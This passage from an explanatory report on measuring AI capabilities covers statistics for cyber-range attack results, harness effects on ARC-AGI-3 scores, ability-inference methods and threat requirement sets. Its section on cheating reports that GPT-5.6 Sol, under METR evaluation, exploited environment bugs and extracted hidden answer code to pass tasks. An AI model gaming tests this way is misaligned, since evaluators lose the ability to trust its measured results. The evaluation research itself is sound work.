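Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With ten attempts, 3 successes give an interval of about 11% to 60%, and 6 successes give about 31% to 83%.

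The intervals overlap a lot, but that alone doesn't prove the checkpoints are equally good, so it helps to test the difference directly. Together, the two checkpoints succeeded in nine of twenty attempts. If they were equally good, chance would split those nine successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. The completions on this network are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better.

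AISI also has evidence from a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which the newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one had never finished. AISI's view that the newer checkpoint is stronger is therefore reasonable, but a reader who saw only the cell for The Last Ones couldn't be confident of it. With 50 attempts each at the same success rates, the intervals would be 19% to 44% and 46% to 72%, which don't overlap, so that cell alone would be enough to support AISI's view.

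Fifty attempts at a 20-hour task are expensive, so it makes sense to collect more information from each one. AISI also counts the steps that a model completes. The older Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. The step count distinguishes a model that nearly finishes from one that gets stuck at the start, which a pass-or-fail score can't do. The steps aren't independent, however, because a model that fails at step 9 may never get to try step 10, so ten attempts don't provide 320 independent observations.

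### What zero successes means

Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts at The Last Ones and never finished. A 0% in the cell would not mean that the model cannot do the task, because ten failures are too few to show that.

If a model's true success rate is $p$, the chance that it fails $n$ independent attempts in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with $n$ failures is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound of

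$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten attempts, the bound is about 26%, so a model that succeeds a quarter of the time could plausibly fail all ten. AISI gave some older models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, only five attempts at the full budget, for which the bound is 45%.

To show with 95% confidence that a system's success rate on a task is below a 10% cut-off, an evaluator needs 29 failures in a row. Showing that it is below 1%, which might be the relevant cut-off if one success would be catastrophic, takes 299. Few evaluators can run that many attempts at a long task, so "no success in ten attempts" is a more accurate entry than "0%".

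The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they may not be. If a badly configured tool breaks every attempt, ten failures are no more informative than one. Repeating a question in the same words has a similar weakness, because a model may fail at that wording and succeed at another. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking for the same knowledge in several ways.

Ten attempts at one network also measure performance only on that network, not on corporate networks in general. For its time horizons, AISI uses resampling to account for uncertainty from both the choice of tasks and the variation between attempts. A program draws tasks at random from the set, allowing repeats, then draws attempts for each task in the same way and recalculates the horizon. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The interval is wider when the estimated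 horizon depends heavily on a few tasks, as it does among the longest tasks in AISI's set.

### The same model under different conditions

Confidence intervals account only for random variation. Changing the test conditions can shift a score by far more, and repeating the test under the same conditions will not reveal this effect.

On one day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains that the two scores came from different harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal and the same for every developer's models, and a model remembers only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features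 that the developer built for its own model. Astra's keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much these features matter. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the harness that was official at the time. That harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the older messages, Sol scored 38.3%.

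Astra's two best scores also came from different reasoning settings, "max" for the 62.7% in the Standard harness and "high" for the 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. At max, Astra scored 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness, so the harness still accounts for about 36 points. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in that harness, well above its best score in the Standard one.

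The higher score is the better entry for measuring Astra's full ability, but the Standard score is better for comparing Astra with another company's model because the conditions are the same. Mixing the two in one comparison is a serious mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure without mentioning the harness in the same sentence. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

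A test result also depends on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. GPT-5.5 fell short on one of AISI's six longest cyber tasks under the 2.5-million-token limit, but solved it on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that the results understate what newer models can do. It allowed 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit.

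The simulated network was an easy target in some ways. It had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alerts. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks it already has access to.

### When a model cheats

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task didn't allow. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways.

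| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

None of these ways to score the cheating attempts is obviously right. Counting them all as failures probably understates Sol's skill at software work, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The exploits are also evidence of skill at finding flaws in software, but that belongs in a different row of the matrix from skill at building it.

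METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the horizon might have been different with other instructions. METR's written judgment would be a better entry in a matrix than any of the three numbers.

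### What a cell should contain

A usable cell needs enough information for a reader to judge whether it can be compared with the cell next to it. The table below gives this information for AISI's result with the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test and result | The Last Ones: finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| Checkpoint | Mythos Preview, newer than the one in AISI's first report |
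| Date | May 2026 (publication) |
| Harness | No details in AISI's post |
| Budget | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Safeguards on or off | No information in AISI's post |
| Number of runs | 10 |
| 95% interval | 31% to 83% |

Safeguards can make a model appear less capable than it is, because a refusal can look like inability. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual guardrails. A matrix that includes results from both kinds of model should label which kind produced each result.

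If the cell holds a level instead of a raw result, it also needs the cut-off and the rule for scoring disputed attempts. AISI gives most of this information in one sentence about an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It estimates that the model, in AISI's test setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if those tasks are similar to the ones in AISI's set.

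## How general abilities are inferred from many test scores

Irregular's method for setting a level works when an evaluator has many tasks for one capability, sorted by difficulty. Published results rarely come in that form. Most are average scores on benchmarks that different groups built for different purposes, and most systems have scores on only a few of these benchmarks. The invented table below shows a small example of the problem.

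| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System F | 50% | 18% | – |
| System G | – | 50% | 18% |
| System H | – | – | 50% |

Analysts can turn scores like these into an ability table in two ways. They can infer the abilities from the scores, using patterns in the data to determine how many there are. Or they can list the abilities in advance and work out how much of each one every test question requires.

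### Extracting abilities from scores

Factor analysis is the oldest tool for the first route. It grew out of the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 observation that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence explained the pattern.

Factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, called factors, plus noise:

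$$x_{ij} = \lambda_{j1} f_{i1} + \lambda_{j2} f_{i2} + \dots + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is system $i$'s score on benchmark $j$, $f_{i1}$ is the system's level on the first factor, and $\lambda_{j1}$ is the benchmark's loading on that factor, meaning how strongly scores on the benchmark depend on it. If there is only one factor and analysts rescale all scores to have the same average and spread, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Analysts start from the correlations, look for loadings that would reproduce them, and add factors until the remaining correlations look like noise. To decide when to stop, they often run the same procedure on random data with the same number of systems and benchmarks, and keep only the factors that are larger than those from the random data.

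Researchers who have inferred abilities from language models' test scores disagree about how many there are. According to the ADeLe Team, a group that favours fixing the list of abilities in advance, David Ilić (2023) found a single general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports one, which accounted for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so the factor explains at least about 58% of the variation on each (0.76 squared).

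Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to look for the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. It found two such sums, or components. The first captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only "borderline significant". It separated models that are good at working through tasks on a computer, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, from models with the opposite strengths. The paper calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

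*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) also has three components, but they are general capability, reasoning and programming, so it doesn't mean much that both papers have three.

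Some of these models fit their data poorly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the three-factor model's fit was below the standard social scientists normally accept, which Burnell and colleagues expected with so few systems. It also describes an attempt to sort the tasks on a public leaderboard into abilities chosen beforehand. The researchers couldn't get an acceptable fit and settled on two factors, one of which loaded heavily on every benchmark.

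### Why the counts disagree

Factor analysis detects only abilities on which the systems in the sample differ. If every system reads English equally well, reading can't explain why some score higher than others, so no reading factor appears, even though every task requires reading. The same is true of an ability that every system lacks. The ADeLe Team argues that this makes the method much less reliable for AI than for people, because human abilities have a fairly stable structure, whereas each new generation of models changes the population. The results also depend on which tests are used, and the team notes that Epoch AI's data came mostly from reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

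Comparing models released years apart also inflates the general factor, because such models differ on almost any task. Two benchmarks with a few results spread over several years will therefore correlate strongly. Epoch AI says this partly explains some high correlations between benchmarks on which current models do differ, such as METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. For its component analysis, Epoch AI also estimated missing scores from the nearest neighbours in the data, which may make the pattern look more regular than it is.

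The ADeLe Team also thinks it is inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are "jagged", or very uneven. This objection seems too strong, because the number of factors describes how systems differ from each other, not how many abilities each one has. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) measured six models from Google and OpenAI and found that their profiles had very similar shapes. All six were strong in language and factual memory and weak in reasoning about objects. If most models are uneven in the same way, factor analysis won't detect the unevenness and will find mainly a difference in overall level. Finding a single general factor therefore doesn't guarantee that a model with high scores is good at everything.

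Whether a general factor can be used to predict missing scores in a capability matrix depends on what causes the factor. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on many of them at once because customers want them all. Scores look much the same in both worlds. In the deep world, good results in mathematics and coding are evidence that a model would do well on a biology test nobody has run. In the contingent world, they are weak evidence, since the developer may not have worked on biology. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

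### Item response theory

Factor analysis is awkward when most of the table is blank. Item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams, copes better because it gives test questions and test-takers positions on the same scale:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is the question's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates weaker systems from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With $a = 1.5$, a system with ability 2 has an 82% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and an 18% chance on a question of difficulty 3. With $a = 0.5$, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the result is weaker evidence of the system's ability.

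The same formula can fill the blanks in the table of Systems F, G and H if we apply it to whole benchmarks and use average scores in place of probabilities. Suppose $a = 1.5$ for all three benchmarks. System F scores 50% on Benchmark 1, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 18% on Benchmark 2, so that benchmark is one unit harder. System G scores 50% on Benchmark 2, which puts it one unit above F. By the same reasoning, H is one unit above G. The formula then predicts that H would score about 95% on Benchmark 1 and that F would score about 5% on Benchmark 3. F and H have no benchmark in common, but they can be compared because G shares one with each of them.

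In practice, analysts don't know $a$ in advance, so they estimate every ability, difficulty and discrimination together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. The predictions also depend on all three benchmarks measuring the same ability. If Benchmark 1 tested vision and the other two tested coding, H's predicted 95% would be unreliable.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch AI Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to many real benchmarks. It gives each model one number and each benchmark its own curve, which converts that number into an expected score on the benchmark. This lets Epoch AI compare models from different periods even after the older benchmarks have become too easy.

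The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A five-point gap therefore has no meaning by itself, and readers have to look at the curves to see what it means for actual tests.

A single number predicts a model's benchmark scores fairly well. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and individual benchmarks, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. Part of this correlation is circular, since Epoch AI calculates the index from those same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents the underlying method, acknowledges that a single number can't fully describe capabilities, because one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images.

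This limit is clearer when people take the same tests. Most people get nearly everything right on the puzzles in ARC-AGI, an abstract reasoning benchmark, but do about as well as guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both people and models.

A 2026 extension of the index therefore uses four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has four loadings, and its expected score depends on the weighted sum of a test-taker's four abilities. The model also includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. It is Bayesian, which means that it starts from stated assumptions, updates them with the data, and gives a range of plausible values for every ability. Its creators named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

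| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science exams and hard mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and remote work | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older benchmarks, now mostly too easy | Below people, but no frontier model has taken the tests that best define this axis |

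The extension predicts held-out scores much better than the one-number version, but its table of test-takers and benchmarks is only 6% full, with about six scores for the average test-taker. With so few scores, many different sets of abilities explain the data equally well, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets.

The creators got one set of axes only after adding two assumptions. The first required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists, and committees at least as good as their members, on every axis. The second favoured results in which each new release in a model family was better than the one before, but did not require this. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on the agentic axis. In those four runs, the best models were still below the average adult in fluid intelligence.

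Both assumptions are reasonable, but they mean that some entries in the table aren't measurements. On the legacy axis, a recent model's position comes mostly from the assumption that new releases improve. On the science axis, models since 2023 have been above the human groups, but this probably reflects their broad recall of facts more than their ability to do research. The fit predates the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

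### Fixing the abilities first

Zhou and colleagues take the second route with a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. Researchers choose the abilities before seeing any scores, grade each test question by how much of each ability it demands, and then find the demand level at which each model starts to fail.

The list has 18 dimensions. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday facts. The last two are volume, which is based on how long a person would need for the task, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the task is to have appeared before. Atypicality is included because a model may have memorised a common question. A separate measure covers how hard it is to guess the answer, which isn't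 an ability.

Each dimension has a written rubric that describes levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three sample questions for each level. In one classic puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which categories contain which others might be level 4 for logic and level 0 for modelling other minds.

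GPT-4o applied the rubrics because grading by hand would cost too much. It graded 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all 18 dimensions, for a total of 289,944 grades. Five people also graded a sample and agreed on consensus grades. GPT-4o's grades had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. To measure one ability, they kept only the questions that demanded no other ability at a higher level. The rest of their method resembles Irregular's with a 50% cut-off, except that they fitted a smooth curve to the success rates and drew the data for many abilities from the same questions.

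For example, Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, averaged 62% on 3,785 natural science questions, which gave it an ability of 4.3. Adding many copies of the level 5 questions would lower the average to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same. Adding more models to the study wouldn't change the ability, since each model's curve depends only on its own answers. This is the main advantage over the ECI, where new models and benchmarks can shift the scale for every model.

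The profiles show differences that an average would hide. Larger models score higher on knowledge. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, do better at logic, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, though only about 300 questions test the last of these. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* version, uses the method to explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. The same model can score above 90% on an easy "reasoning" test and below 15% on a hard one.

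### Predicting success and failure

In the earlier example, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0) because it is two levels short on the second ability, even though it has three levels to spare on the third. Improving the third ability wouldn't help. Raising the second from 2 to 4 would give the system roughly an even chance of succeeding, since an ability of 4 means a 50% success rate at level 4.

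This prediction assumes that a strength can't make up for a weakness. The two abilities that the task needs have an average surplus of half a level, so averaging them would predict success. The four-axis version of the ECI assumes instead that a strong ability can compensate for a weak one. In another version, which required every ability at once, the calculation didn't converge.

To make actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a small statistical model for each AI system, instead of relying on subtraction. They train it on the demand levels of past questions and the system's results on them. They compare these models with two methods that use the text of the question: a language model trained to predict success, and a simpler model based on numerical summaries of the words.

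The measure of accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The averages below give more weight to stronger models.

| Method | New questions from familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
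| Word summaries | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

Predictions from demand levels are no better than the trained language model's on familiar tasks, but they worsen less on unfamiliar ones. This matters because risk assessors usually want to know about tasks that nobody has tested. But for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on unseen benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. The decline was generally larger for reasoning models, which are more like today's frontier systems.

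Microsoft says the method predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That number may come from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. If so, "accuracy" is the wrong word, because AUROC measures ranking, not the share of correct predictions.

### What benchmarks actually measure

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Without it, an evaluator may put a correct score in the wrong row of a capability matrix. Zhou and colleagues use demand levels to check benchmarks for two faults. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if it doesn't cover a good range of difficulty in the intended ability, and it lacks specificity if success also depends on other abilities.

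They found both faults often. Chinese civil service exam questions, which AI researchers use to test logical reasoning, also make considerable demands on most of the other abilities, so a model could fail them for reasons that have little to do with logic. The questions in TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, cover too narrow a range of difficulty to show much about how good a model is.

The ADeLe Team gives each of 14 benchmarks a validity percentage. This appears to be the number of abilities that the benchmark both claims to measure and does measure, divided by the number that it either claims to measure or does measure. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40%, or two abilities out of five. MMLU-Pro, a popular test of knowledge across many subjects, scored 17%, and nine of the 14 scored zero.

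A benchmark that scores zero may still be related to its subject, because the test is strict. Questions that require logic, for example, don't count as measuring it unless they cover enough levels of difficulty. The percentages also depend on how the team translated each designer's description into its own 18 dimensions. Still, the finding is a problem for any matrix that names its rows after benchmarks. It also weakens the first route, because factor analysis can't separate abilities that the benchmarks always test together.

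### Other lists of abilities

The OECD's scales also start from a fixed list, but experts assign the levels. The ADeLe Team considers its approach more robust because it uses results from real models, but accepts that the OECD's is simpler and useful for policymakers. Experts can also judge abilities that written questions can't test. ADeLe's first version covers only text, so it leaves out navigation, images and robotics.

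Google DeepMind published another taxonomy of cognitive abilities in March 2026. The ADeLe Team thinks this taxonomy is better grounded than an earlier proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses categories from human intelligence research to score progress towards general AI as a percentage. The team objects that neither has a common scale for tasks and systems, so neither can predict which tasks a system will fail. The team is judging rivals to its own method, but its objection about prediction is sound.

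In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues used a list of this kind to help companies decide which work to give to AI. They began with 18 abilities in four groups: memory, control of attention and planning, understanding of objects and space, and social skills. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated how much of each ability nearly 20,000 benchmark questions required. The two models' ratings for attention and prospective memory (remembering to do something later) didn't agree, so the researchers dropped those abilities. They then merged the other 16 into eight, because questions that required one ability often required certain others too.

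The researchers surveyed 410 employees to find out what work requires. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job, then divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most for each activity. The researchers combined these weights with the models' profiles to get suitability scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, mainly because of its advantage in planning and combining information.

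The study also has a more flexible way to combine abilities when it infers profiles from test results. For each ability $k$ that a question needs, let $m_k$ be the system's level minus the question's demand. The chance of success is $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where

$$z = \alpha - \frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} e^{-\tau m_k}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of abilities the question needs, and $\alpha$ is a constant. $\tau$ controls how much a weakness matters. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the formula averages the surpluses and shortfalls. When $\tau$ is very large, only the weakest ability counts. In the example above, the relevant differences are −2 and 3. With $\alpha = 0$, averaging gives a 62% chance of success, counting only the weakest ability gives 12%, and the researchers' choice of $\tau = 1$ gives 21%.

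They chose that value by inventing systems with known profiles, simulating their answers, and checking how well the method recovered the profiles. Because they used the same formula to simulate and analyse the answers, the check shows only that the method works if the formula is right. It doesn't show that real tasks combine abilities as the formula assumes.

Prunty and colleagues point out another limitation of the suitability scores. Employees said how important each ability was to their work, but not how much of it the work required. Planning may be the most important ability for two jobs even though one needs far more of it. A model with a high score is therefore a better match for a job than other models, but it may still fail at that job.

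### Does the choice of list matter?

One objection to the second route is that someone has to choose the list of abilities. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory because they considered it uninformative for AI systems. Prunty and colleagues included it, although the two teams share several members.

The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice isn't very important, as long as researchers test how well the list predicts performance and keep the dimensions that help. In support of this, Zhou and colleagues got comparably good predictions from 11 broad dimensions, and even from the six most useful specific ones. But that result also weakens the claim that there are 18 separate abilities, because if six predict about as well, accurate prediction can't show that the other 12 belong on the list. Accurate prediction is enough reason to use ADeLe for forecasting, but a weaker reason to treat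 each row of a profile as a distinct capability.

Both lists also draw heavily on human psychology, and AI systems may do the same tasks differently. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people depend on planning and learned procedures, while a model may succeed by matching patterns from its training data. In that case, a rubric that grades a task by what a person needs could give the wrong demand level for a model. Comparing predictions with how models perform in real use would help reveal such errors.

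The test questions limit what the scales can measure. According to Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, about 35% of them come from MMLU-Pro. Few questions reach level 5, so the best models' abilities lie near or beyond the end of the data. To complete each curve, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20 and give that assumption half the weight in the fit. An ability level above 5 is therefore partly a guess about how a model would do on questions that nobody has written. In the workplace study, no question reached level 5 on any of the eight merged abilities, yet five of the six models received factual memory levels between about 5.7 and 6.3.

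### Models without profiles

The published profiles cover few of the systems that matter most for risk today. The 15 models in the ADeLe preprint are six from OpenAI (ending with o1), five versions of Meta's Llama, and four small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1. None are from Anthropic or Google. Microsoft also mentions results for GPT-5, which isn't in the preprint.

The workplace study adds three Google models, the strongest being Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three of OpenAI's smaller models. It doesn't include Claude either, or any of the four models in OpenAI's matrix. It also tested the models without the tools and outside memory they often have in practice. Prunty and colleagues note that these can make up for a weakness, for example when monitoring software keeps track of things a model would otherwise forget.

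Neither study has a row for finding software flaws or troubleshooting a laboratory experiment, so anyone predicting threats from these profiles must first establish which general abilities each threat requires.

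## Which combinations of capabilities make a harm possible

In Irregular's framework, a system poses a threat if its capability profile meets any one of that threat's requirement sets in full. A requirement set is a combination of capabilities, each at a certain minimum level, needed to carry out the threat in a particular way. Most threats have several requirement sets because people can usually carry them out in several ways.

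Irregular gives the example of AI agents that attack large corporate networks without human help. A model that can only write targeted phishing messages doesn't pose this threat, however convincing the messages are. The risk rises sharply if the model also has basic knowledge of how to exploit security flaws and move through a network.

### The rule as a formula

Let $c_k$ be the system's level on capability $k$, and let $r_{jk}$ be the minimum level of that capability in requirement set $j$. The rule is then

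$$\text{the system poses the threat} \iff \bigvee_{j}\ \bigwedge_{k}\ (c_k \ge r_{jk})$$

The symbol $\bigwedge$ means that the system must reach the minimum for every capability in a set, and $\bigvee$ means that doing so for one set is enough.

Suppose a threat depends on three capabilities, X, Y and Z, and has two requirement sets. A 0 means the set doesn't require the capability.

| | X | Y | Z |
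|---|---|---|---|
| System's level | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Set 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Set 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The system fails Set 1 because its Y is one level too low. It fails Set 2 on both Y and Z. If a new version gains one level in Y, its profile becomes (4, 3, 1), which meets Set 1, so the new version poses the threat.

Y is the bottleneck because both sets need it at level 3, so improving only X and Z wouldn't make the threat possible. A system at (5, 2, 5) doesn't pose the threat even though its average is 4, while a system at (0, 3, 3) does with an average of 2.

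The bottleneck depends on the system as well as the threat. A system at (3, 3, 2) is one level short of Set 1 on X and one level short of Set 2 on Z. It has no single bottleneck, since a one-level improvement on either would make the harm possible. An evaluator who tracked only X would miss the danger if the next version scored (3, 3, 3).

Safety engineers have long used similar logic in fault trees. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends adapting them for AI. An analyst traces an unwanted event back to its causes, using AND where several causes must occur together and OR where any one is enough. The analyst then looks for the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the event. Requirement sets should be minimal in the same way. If the list already includes (4, 3, 0), adding (4, 3, 2) changes nothing.

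Fault trees can also include conditions unrelated to the AI's abilities. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, an AI-enabled disinformation campaign destabilises an election partly because human overseers fail to detect the fakes. A capability profile has no entry for this failure, so an AI that meets a requirement set may still be unable to cause the harm.

### Starting from the attack

The formula is only useful once analysts have found the requirement sets. One approach is to start with an attack and work out what it requires. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, do this for Google DeepMind. Their framework has four stages:

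1. Choose a set of representative attacks.
2. Find the phases that cost attackers the most.
3. Build or select tests of whether an AI system could make those phases cheaper.
4. Run the tests and estimate how much the system would reduce the cost of an attack.

For the first stage, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents. They settled on seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service (overwhelming a website or network so that it stops working).

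For the second stage, the researchers combined data from past incidents with a survey of ten security experts at Google. The experts considered 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards and estimated the resources a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers converted working days into money and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

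| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance (learning about the target) | 7 of 13 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (such as taking data) | 5 of 13 | 18% |
| Exploitation (using a flaw) | 4 of 13 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 of 13 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 of 13 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 of 13 | 3% |

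The shares add up to about 100%, so they are probably averages over all 13 attacks, including those in which a phase was cheap. Excluding one unusually expensive attack lowers the share for actions on objectives from 18% to 11%.

This kind of bottleneck is weaker than the one in the X, Y and Z example. A phase that takes 10% of the budget makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, and real attackers got through all of these phases. The shares are still a good guide to where AI could save attackers the most. If AI made weaponization free, an average attack would cost about a third less, while making installation free would save only 3%.

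However, the cost estimates are for skilled professionals. A phase that takes an expert two days may have a low estimate but be impossible for a novice. The phases at the bottom of the table may therefore still matter to an evaluator who is mainly worried about novices.

The researchers used 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental Google model, solved 11 of them, six from the ten in the two easiest groups and five from the 40 harder ones. Its success rate was 40% for avoiding detection and about 6% for exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mostly helped them work faster and on a larger scale.

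Those scores are far out of date, as GPT-6 Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system show. The finding about test coverage is probably less outdated. Most cyber evaluations concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected phases such as reconnaissance and staying hidden, even though AI showed potential in those phases. Starting from the whole attack makes such gaps easier to see. Google DeepMind also used the framework, and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes results on the 50 challenges, according to the Future of Life Institute.

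Analysts can do similar work outside cybersecurity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control over AI, step by step from the initial hazard to the harm.

### Starting from the capabilities

The main weakness of starting from known attacks is that analysts may overlook new ones. People chose the methods in the 13 case studies because they suited human teams, and an AI system with different strengths might use others.

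*A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities* starts with every possible combination of cognitive capabilities and works toward the harms each could enable. According to the post, this reduces confirmation bias because analysts don't start with a danger they already believe in and look for capabilities that might lead to it.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. If each capability is either present or absent, $n$ capabilities give $2^n$ combinations. For the post's shortest and longest lists, of 15 and 50 capabilities, that means:

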